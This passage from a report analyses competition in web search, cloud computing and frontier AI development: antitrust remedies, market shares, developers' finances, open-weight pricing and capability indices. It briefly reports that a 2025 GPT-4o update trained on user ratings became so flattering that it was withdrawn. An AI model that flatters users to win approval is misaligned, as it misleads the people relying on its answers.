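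A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Of the 81 per cent who accepted, 46 per cent were still using Bing two months later. Some preferred it, but 42 per cent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The researchers then fitted a model to these results and simulated several changes to the American desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only competitors.

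| Simulated change | Google's share | Effect on each user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its query and click data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone knows both products and chooses freely | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |

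In the model, most people prefer Google even when they know Bing well. Habit and unfamiliarity with Bing explain about 13 percentage points of Google's share. Without them, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would fall only from about 8,000 to 6,300. The experiment left out phones, where changing the default may be harder.

### The 2025 remedies and the appeals

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app, and from tying payments to placements that last longer than a year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own. The remedies last six years.

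The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or offer users a choice of search engines. He also let it keep paying for default placement, because a ban would have hurt the companies that receive the money. In the simulations, the data sharing he ordered hardly changes market shares. They change most when Google loses the default, but that leaves many people with a search engine they like less.

The simulations leave out the search index, the list of web pages an engine can show, so they may understate what rivals could gain from the order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, writes that Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. It worries that Mehta narrowed the order so much that the sharing may have little effect. Google and the government also disagree about how to carry out the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching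 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Google wants the whole finding overturned and argues that it won by competing on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

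### Search after the arrival of AI assistants

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in April 2025, the first witness made them a central topic. Mehta found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they once got through search, but that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. No existing rival had taken share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market.

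Other evidence from 2025 is mixed. Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, testified in May that searches in its Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Google's search revenue in the third quarter was about 15 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Search-engine shares are a poor measure of this change because they leave out questions that people put to chatbots. Suppose Google handles 90 of every 100 searches, and then every search engine loses a fifth of its searches to chatbots. Google would still have 90 per cent of the search market, but it would handle only 72 of the original 100 searches.

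Google now often places an AI-written summary above its links. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Fewer clicks give Google less of the data that is supposed to improve its results and so attract more users.

### What AI developers learn from their users

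A conversation with a chatbot is harder to learn from than a click. Someone who stops typing may have found the answer or given up. Users can rate answers, but they may reward the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new training signal in an update of its GPT-4o model. This and other changes made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

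Coding gives a clearer signal, since a programmer either keeps a suggested change or rejects it. The company behind Cursor, a code editor, retrains its suggestion model on these choices several times a day. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. This feedback loop is close to the one in search, but Cursor also relied on other companies' frontier models for harder work. The firm that learns most from users may therefore be the one that owns the product, even if it doesn't develop frontier models.

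Frontier developers can't use all the data that passes through their models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic only began asking consumers for permission to train on their conversations in August 2025. Developers can also improve a model in other ways, for example by training it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Using AI to speed up AI research is a different kind of feedback, and it doesn't require outside users.

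xAI and DeepSeek came close to the frontier within about two years of starting, with far fewer users than OpenAI, which is the strongest evidence against a powerful user-data loop. Followers can also train their models on a leader's answers, which is called distillation. Bing similarly learned from what users of Microsoft's browser clicked on Google. In December 2010 Google planted arbitrary results for about 100 nonsense queries, and several appeared on Bing within about two weeks. But Microsoft could see only a small part of Google's data this way, whereas a customer of an AI developer can collect millions of answers.

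### Switching between AI assistants

Users have switched between AI assistants more than they did between Google and Bing. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from about 87 per cent in January 2025 to about 65 per cent a year later, while Gemini's rose from about 6 to about 21 per cent. These figures exclude use through apps and inside other products.

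A leading firm can lose market share without losing customers. If it has 50 of 100 customers and gains another 50 while the market grows to 400, its share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical managers in mid-2025 and found something similar among businesses. Only 11 per cent had changed their AI supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had halved since 2023, to 25 per cent. Even where changing models takes little new code, programmers must test the new model and rewrite instructions that suited the old one. As growth slows, there will be fewer new customers to win, and this reluctance to switch will protect the leaders more.

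Default placement is already spreading to AI. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had started paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would support a new version of Apple's Siri assistant. Unlike Samsung, Apple is reportedly paying Google, at about $1 billion a year, which suggests that Apple was buying a capability it lacked and not just selling access to its users. Placement also has limits. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, but Copilot's site had only about 1 per cent of chatbot visits in Similarweb's figures, which don't count use inside Microsoft's programs.

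Stored history could discourage switching more than a default setting does. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so someone who switches to a new assistant may at first get worse answers even if its model is better. In October 2025 Anthropic began letting users import the memory a competing assistant had stored about them. A written summary can carry over someone's preferences and current projects. But an assistant that also manages email, calendars and files is harder to replace, because the user has to reconnect each account and learn what the new assistant can be trusted to do.

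## Cloud computing, where early sales led to a few large suppliers

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software tools over the internet instead of buying and running the machines. Like web search, it earned money almost from the start, and its suppliers have heavy fixed costs. Yet no single firm took over the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, the pioneer, had 26 per cent of the world market, Microsoft had 19 per cent and Google had 16 per cent.

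### The order of entry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began renting out storage in March 2006 and virtual servers that August. A server cost ten cents an hour, so the service was useful to a start-up long before it could replace a bank's own data centre.

The length of Amazon's lead depends on which products count as equivalent. Google released App Engine, a service for running web applications, in April 2008, and Microsoft began charging for Azure, its cloud, in February 2010. Microsoft did not put ordinary virtual servers like Amazon's on general sale until April 2013, and Google followed that December, about seven years after Amazon first offered them. Jeff Bezos later said that Amazon had faced no like-minded competition for seven years, which he called extraordinary luck.

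Amazon added to its luck by keeping AWS's results private until April 2015, when it reported a quarterly operating profit of $265 million on sales of $1.57 billion. Christiano's argument about entry depends on outsiders being able to see that a product makes money. Microsoft and Google entered the market without these figures, but they might have moved faster if they had seen them.

Synergy Research Group estimates each supplier's market share. The table combines its figures from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*, Synergy's own *Cloud Market Share Trends* and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

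| Third quarter of | Market size | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum of the three squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $45 billion | 33% | 20% | 10% | 1,589 |
| 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

The last column accounts for nearly all of the HHI, since the smaller suppliers together added only about 65 points in 2026. Akimitsu gives an index of 1,410 for cloud computing, the same as the 2025 figure, and the market has become less concentrated since. Microsoft's share is harder to follow over time because in 2024 Synergy Research Group changed how it treats the company, according to a footnote to its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*.

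Amazon's quarterly cloud sales nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but its market share fell by seven percentage points because rivals grew faster.

### How the later entrants caught up

Rapid growth gave followers new business to win. Quarterly spending rose by about $61 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The shares in the table imply that Google won about a fifth of the increase, as much as Amazon, despite starting at less than half Amazon's size. That raised Google's share of the market from 13 to 16 per cent. If the market had grown by only 5 per cent, winning the same share of new spending would have raised it to about 13.4 per cent.

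Followers also needed money to build ahead of their sales. Google's cloud division, which includes its office software, lost about $20 billion between 2018 and 2022 and made its first quarterly operating profit in early 2023. Profits from advertising covered those losses. In 2020, its parent company made an operating profit of $41 billion even after the cloud division lost $5.6 billion. A firm with no other profitable business would have needed investors willing to fund years of losses.

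Microsoft's main advantage was that most large companies already used its software. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for software to run on their clouds than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. So Microsoft's existing customers helped it catch up with Amazon, and its software prices made it harder for Google to catch up with Microsoft.

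Money and existing customers were not enough by themselves. Hewlett-Packard had both, but announced in October 2015 that it would close its public cloud.

Some buyers want more than one supplier. In 2019 the US Department of Defense awarded Microsoft alone a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the department cancelled it in 2021. In December 2022 it divided a replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Other buyers want an alternative to a particular supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Walmart, Amazon's rival in retailing, had told some of its technology suppliers not to run its software on AWS.

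This demand is real but limited. The CMA found that few small and medium-sized customers use several clouds yet, and that large customers still generally keep most of their spending with one main supplier. If the customers who make up half of all spending each gave a fifth of their budget to a second supplier, those contracts would amount to 10 per cent of the market. That would be enough to help a third firm survive, but not to bring it level with the first.

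### Why several large suppliers could survive

A cloud supplier can open in one region with a few services, then build more data centres as customers arrive. The leader also has to build more as it gains customers, which means much of its cost rises with its sales.

Suppose software development and a worldwide network cost a supplier $5 billion a year however many customers it has, while servers, buildings and power cost 60 cents for each dollar of sales. A supplier with sales of $100 billion then spends 65 cents per dollar of sales, and one with $50 billion spends 70 cents. A supplier with $10 billion spends $1.10 and loses money. With these costs, a firm can compete on price at half the leader's size but not at a tenth of it. As the market grows, more firms can reach the necessary size.

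Large cloud suppliers needed both low costs and some protection from price competition, which eliminates profit when firms sell identical products. They had that protection because their services differ and moving between them is expensive. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. The difficulty of switching stops a newcomer from taking the leaders' customers, but it also lets several large suppliers recover what they spend on data centres.

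### What keeps smaller suppliers small

Scale is the first obstacle for competitors, and much of the spending on data centres, networks and servers is a sunk cost. Customers also want a wide range of services from one supplier, and AWS offers more than 200. Rackspace, an early competitor of Amazon, began selling technical support for AWS in 2015. By 2025 some small suppliers were growing fast, but small suppliers as a group were steadily losing market share, according to Synergy Research Group.

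Suppliers charge *egress fees* for moving data out of their clouds, which makes it harder for customers to leave. Suppose a company stores a million gigabytes at two cents a gigabyte each month, and the egress fee is five cents a gigabyte. Moving everything to a rival would cost $50,000 in egress fees, as much as two and a half months of storage. According to the research firm Gartner, cited in a comment in TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, most customers spend 10 to 15 per cent of their cloud bills on egress. That figure overstates the cost of switching, because customers also pay these fees when they send data to their own users.

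The CMA considered egress fees an important barrier, especially for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that abolishing the fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should concentrate on how large suppliers bundle their products. Technical obstacles support their doubts about fees, because a company that has built its software around one cloud's databases and security tools has to rewrite some of it and retrain staff to switch clouds, even if moving the data is free.

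Discounts for committed spending can force a rival to offer a much deeper discount to win part of a customer's work than to win all of it. Suppose a customer promises to buy $10 million of services a year at list price and gets 10 per cent off, so it pays $9 million. If it moves $2 million of that work elsewhere and loses the whole discount, it still pays the first supplier $8 million. The second supplier must then charge less than $1 million, half the list price, to save the customer any money. A rival able to take all $10 million of the work would only have to charge a little less than $9 million.

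This arithmetic suggests that these discounts hurt small suppliers more than large ones. But the CMA found that suppliers could profitably compete against the discounts, and decided that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits that large suppliers give new customers, but warned that the credits could become harmful if they grew.

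### The British investigation and its consequences

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier in a year.

Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of sales of basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Even the lowest shares in those ranges give an HHI of 1,825, compared with about 1,360 for Synergy's world market. American authorities would generally call the UK and European market highly concentrated and Synergy's moderately concentrated. The difference comes partly from geography and partly from Synergy's broader definition, which also covers tools for building applications and private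 clouds that suppliers host for single customers.

The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent above their level in a well-functioning market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The 5 per cent was illustrative, and the CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge. It recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft *strategic market status*, a designation that lets the regulator impose rules on a particular company.

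Both companies rejected these conclusions, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Microsoft pointed to record investment and rapid change caused by AI.

In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary changes over a formal cloud investigation. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days while British customers switch, even if a customer moves only one service. The limit had been 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. Both also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licences, so in May it opened an investigation into the company's business software.

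A progress check in October found that both companies had reduced the barriers but needed to do more, for example to help customers manage logins across several clouds. The CMA also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open, while AWS welcomed the update and said it had kept investing in tools that work across clouds (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The final ruling is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The CMA is still collecting evidence on switching, including through a questionnaire that closed on 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

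European regulators went further in June, when the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gave its preliminary view that both cloud services are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds.

It is too early to tell whether any of this has made customers switch more often. Amazon's world share began falling years before the waivers, so the decline is not evidence that they work.

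### Specialised AI clouds

After 2022, demand for AI chips allowed a new kind of supplier, the *neocloud*, to enter the market. Neoclouds rent out large numbers of the processors that train and run AI models, but offer few of the other services that Amazon sells. The largest, CoreWeave, started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reports that its quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1 billion in two years. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had 2 per cent of the market, or roughly $3.4 billion in quarterly revenue.

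Neoclouds had no advertising business or office software to pay for their growth, so they borrowed. A neocloud typically signs a multi-year contract with a large customer, borrows against the contract and the chips, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion in debt this way in May 2024 and sold shares to the public in March 2025.

Suppose, for example, that a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan at 10 per cent, which it repays over four years. The customer pays $400 million a year, and running costs are $100 million a year. After loan payments of about $252 million a year, the neocloud keeps about $48 million a year, or $190 million over the four-year contract. That is slightly less than the $200 million it put in, so it makes money only if the chips are still worth something when the contract ends.

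Such a firm also depends heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. When Nscale, a British neocloud, learned that its planned data centre in Essex could not connect to the power grid until the 2030s, Microsoft withdrew as the main customer, as Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026) reports.

Neoclouds have reduced concentration only slightly so far. The combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025, then fell to about 61 per cent in 2026. Part of that fall may be rounding, and neoclouds did not cause all of the rest, since SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's list with 3 per cent and Anthropic entered with 2 per cent. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

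Market shares may also overstate the competition from neoclouds. When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips to serve its own customers, CoreWeave is its supplier as well as its rival. The CMA found in 2025 that renting out AI chips had little effect on the rest of the cloud market, because the chips could not replace ordinary cloud services and few customers other than AI developers used them.

### Which of the two markets AI resembles

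Search and cloud computing differ in what a supplier learns from its users. A search engine can use one person's clicks to improve another's results, although the gain appears to be small. A cloud supplier learns to run data centres more efficiently, but it can't use one customer's payroll records to improve the service for another. AI models sold to businesses resemble cloud computing in this respect, because developers generally leave those customers' data out of training. Consumer chatbots and coding tools are closer to search because they produce feedback that developers can use.

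Switching AI models is more like switching search engines, because it usually takes far less work than moving to another cloud. In Menlo Ventures' survey, 11 per cent of businesses had changed AI supplier, well above the CMA's figure of under 1 per cent for clouds. But the large clouds, which also own stakes in AI developers, sell models alongside their other services, so the difficulty of leaving a cloud could come to protect the models sold with it from competition. The CMA found that AI still played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud but expected it to matter more.

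AI looks more like cloud computing than search because businesses need a second supplier. Few people need a second search engine, but a business built on one AI model is at risk if the developer raises prices or cuts off access. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Keeping a second model ready also costs less than keeping a second cloud ready, because the customer doesn't have to store all its data twice.

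Even so, demand for a second supplier may support fewer AI developers than cloud suppliers. A small cloud supplier can build a small data centre, but a small AI developer that wants to match the best model has to bear the full cost of training one. If training costs $3 billion, it takes 10% of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in sales and 100% for one with $3 billion.

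## How customers, parent companies and investors pay for frontier AI

If a developer's sales don't cover the cost of training its models, somebody else has to pay the rest. The view that useful intermediate systems attract many close rivals assumes that customers provide most of the money. In the third quarter of 2026, customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs and less than half of OpenAI's. Several other frontier developers rely on a parent company that earns its profits elsewhere.

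### What customers pay

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent came from businesses that pay by usage. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. Customers' payments covered both, leaving about $4.2 billion for salaries and everything else.

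Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. The accounts also show a loss of $80 billion, mostly from a non-cash change in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion, but heavy spending on short-term computing moved Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

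OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, as Dina (2026) does in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The table uses the larger figure, which is comparable with Anthropic's.

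| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $34 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $23.5 billion | 43% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $17.6 billion | 97% |

Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies charge for its models as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger but doesn't change its loss, because Anthropic also counts the cloud companies' share as a cost.

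Press reports often use *annualised revenue*, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was near $50 billion in September, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). The $70 billion that many reports give for OpenAI is the level it expects to reach by the end of the year.

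### Bills that today's customers can't cover

Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is more than its annualised revenue. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that 70 per cent by value cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less, with about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to be delivered in June, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

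OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, on revenue of about $35 billion. It forecasts another $40 billion shortfall in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue roughly equals the cash customers pay, customers would cover 44 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2026 and 72 per cent in 2027. In February the company told investors to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion, and by July that figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

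Investors cover the difference. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of its November share sale at $81.3 billion, which matches the 980 million shares offered at $83 each. NPR's headline, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), gives a higher figure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was still trying to complete another $20 billion round in early December.

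Some of these investors are also suppliers. Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April, according to the investment firm InterCapital. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that then spends the $5 billion on its cloud, the investor receives both shares and $5 billion in sales, so such deals are a poor guide to what an investor that sells nothing to the developer would pay.

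### Parent companies and governments

Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba pay for AI with money from their much larger businesses. The table gives their profits and capital spending for 2025 (for Alibaba, the year to March 2025). Capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, so it overstates what they spent on AI.

| Company | Main source of profit | Net profit | Capital spending |
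|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | advertising | $132 billion | $91 billion |
| Amazon | cloud computing and retail | $78 billion | about $130 billion |
| Meta | advertising | $60 billion | $72 billion |
| Alibaba | online retail | about $18 billion | about $12 billion |

In early 2026 the three American companies planned capital spending of about $500 billion for the year. Such a company can fund a frontier model that doesn't cover its own costs. Meta makes no money directly from Muse Wonder, a frontier model it released in October, or from the open-weight model it released three days later, according to *Patience on AI*, a technology analyst's newsletter (Patience, 2026). The same arrangement can work on a smaller scale, as it did for DeepSeek, which began with money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund.

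SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, has drawn on a mix of customers, investors and its parent company. In the third quarter of 2025 xAI reportedly lost $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million, so customers covered about 7 per cent of its costs. It still raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX then raised about $75 billion by selling shares in June. Anthropic, another frontier developer, has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing until May 2029 (吕, *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, 2026).

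Anthropic's payments to Google and Amazon have the same effect. Income from intermediate systems can therefore help support several developers even when one makes most of the sales, if the others own computing power that the leading seller needs. A newcomer without data centres gets none of this money.

Governments pay for much less of frontier AI than customers, parent companies and investors do. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In China, both city investment funds and private investors put money into Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. The clearest example of a state-funded developer is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose Falcon models were among the best open-weight models in 2023 but had fallen behind by 2025.

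### Laboratories with nothing to sell

By April 2026, at least five AI laboratories had each raised more than $400 million before selling anything, to pursue new kinds of general AI.

| Laboratory | Raised before its first product | Founder or best-known founder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | $3 billion by April 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in July 2025 | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI |
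| Humans& | $480 million in January 2026 | Andi Peng, formerly of Anthropic |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion in March 2026 | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | about $1.1 billion in April 2026 | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind |

Only SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, so a distant reward and a famous founder can be enough to start a laboratory. Keeping its leaders is harder. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines, which had begun selling Tinker, a tool for customising open-weight models, in October 2025, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The other three laboratories started too recently to judge.

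Together the five raised about $7.6 billion, less than Anthropic spent on research computing in six months. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that such comparisons are misleading because large developers use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. The first part of his argument doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts, which show that research made up about 80 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. SSI's $3 billion would have paid for less than two months of that research computing. Sutskever may still be right that a new idea can be tested cheaply, in which case SSI would need larger sums only later.

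Sutskever also said in the interview that SSI might change its plan, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because people benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. SSI, the laboratory closest to an all-or-nothing bet, had therefore not ruled out an intermediate product.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Hosting companies compete to offer open-weight models at little more than their running cost. This limits what the developer of a better model can charge:

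highest price = price of the open-weight model + extra value of the better model's work

Suppose a company gains $10 each time an AI model fixes a software fault. An open-weight model succeeds 60 per cent of the time and costs 50 cents per attempt. A leading model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is worth an extra $2 per attempt, so its developer can charge up to $2.50 per attempt. If a new open-weight model succeeds 75 per cent of the time and also costs 50 cents, the most the developer can charge falls to $1, even though the leading model works as well as before. To charge $2.50 again, the developer must raise its model's success rate to 95 per cent.

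As Patience points out, the open-weight model can have this effect without winning many customers, because it is enough that they could switch. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that in each of three periods since 2022, open-weight models matched the period's first leading model in half the time this took in the period before. Leading developers therefore have less time to charge a premium for each advance. But Cloutier and colleagues also describe a cycle in which a leading developer moves ahead again with a new kind of advance, which restores the premium for a time.

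Frontier AI developers faced price competition in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic warned investors that it might have to lower its own prices. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, if its prices had been 26 per cent lower in the first half of the year and usage had stayed the same, its revenue would only just have covered computing for customers and research. Lower prices would probably have increased usage, but Anthropic would have needed more chips to serve it.

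By mid-2026 open-weight models had not eliminated Anthropic's price premium. Anthropic spent only about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue, even though capable Chinese models cost much less. The pressure on prices may be greater for developers whose models are only slightly better than the free ones. Some of it comes from companies that don't need the income, such as Meta, which can give a model away because advertising pays for it. Developers that depend on customers have to compete with that model.

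### Whether revenue pays for the race or attracts investors to it

These figures support two interpretations. The first is that customers' payments sustain frontier developers, and investors advance money that later sales will repay. The second is that investors are betting on AGI, and revenue matters mainly because it persuades them that a developer is getting close to it.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation it received in May. That is four to six times its annualised revenue in October and close to Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $403 billion. An investor could expect such sales without expecting AGI, but AI might have to become far more capable before customers would spend that much. The valuation alone therefore doesn't show whether investors are betting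 on AGI.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that their best public models had the same score on Epoch AI's index in late November. OpenAI was asking investors to value it at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue in September. Anthropic's share price in early December implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, about 17 times its revenue in October. Investors evidently cared about OpenAI's much larger losses. OpenAI was struggling to raise money at the valuation it wanted, and one investor in both companies said they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". A bet on the final prize would instead fit similar valuations for similar models.

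The best evidence for the second reading is xAI, which raised $20 billion when customers were paying for very little of its work. The laboratories without products also support it, though on a much smaller scale. By April 2026, none of them had raised as much as Anthropic spent on research computing in a typical quarter of the first half of that year. Investors were willing to fund new laboratories that had no sales, but apart from xAI they had rarely funded one to compete at the frontier.

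The evidence would be clearer if a developer's sales fell while its research kept progressing. If investors are betting mainly on AGI, the developer should still be able to raise money on similar terms, but if revenue sustains the field, it would have to cut its research spending. A laboratory that demonstrated a major advance but had nothing to sell could also test whether investors would provide tens of billions of dollars for the prospect of AGI alone.

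Loan terms are another test, because a lender receives the same repayments whether or not the borrower builds AGI. Low interest rates on loans to developers would therefore show that lenders are confident in the developers' future income. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow to pay for growth, but OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. In October 2026 lenders were still willing to finance data centres with a creditworthy customer under contract, but yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent.

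## How many frontier AI developers there are and how far apart they stand

At the end of November 2026, at least three developers were within three months of the best AI model, and at least eight were within twelve. Such counts require converting test scores into months.

### How test scores become months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains how the index (ECI) combines benchmarks of different difficulty. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve, which gives the score that a model of ability *C* should get:

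expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50 per cent, and *a* measures how steeply scores rise around that point. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12 per cent, and one with an ability of 160 should score 88 per cent. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and each benchmark's *D* and *a* together, so it can compare models that took few of the same tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

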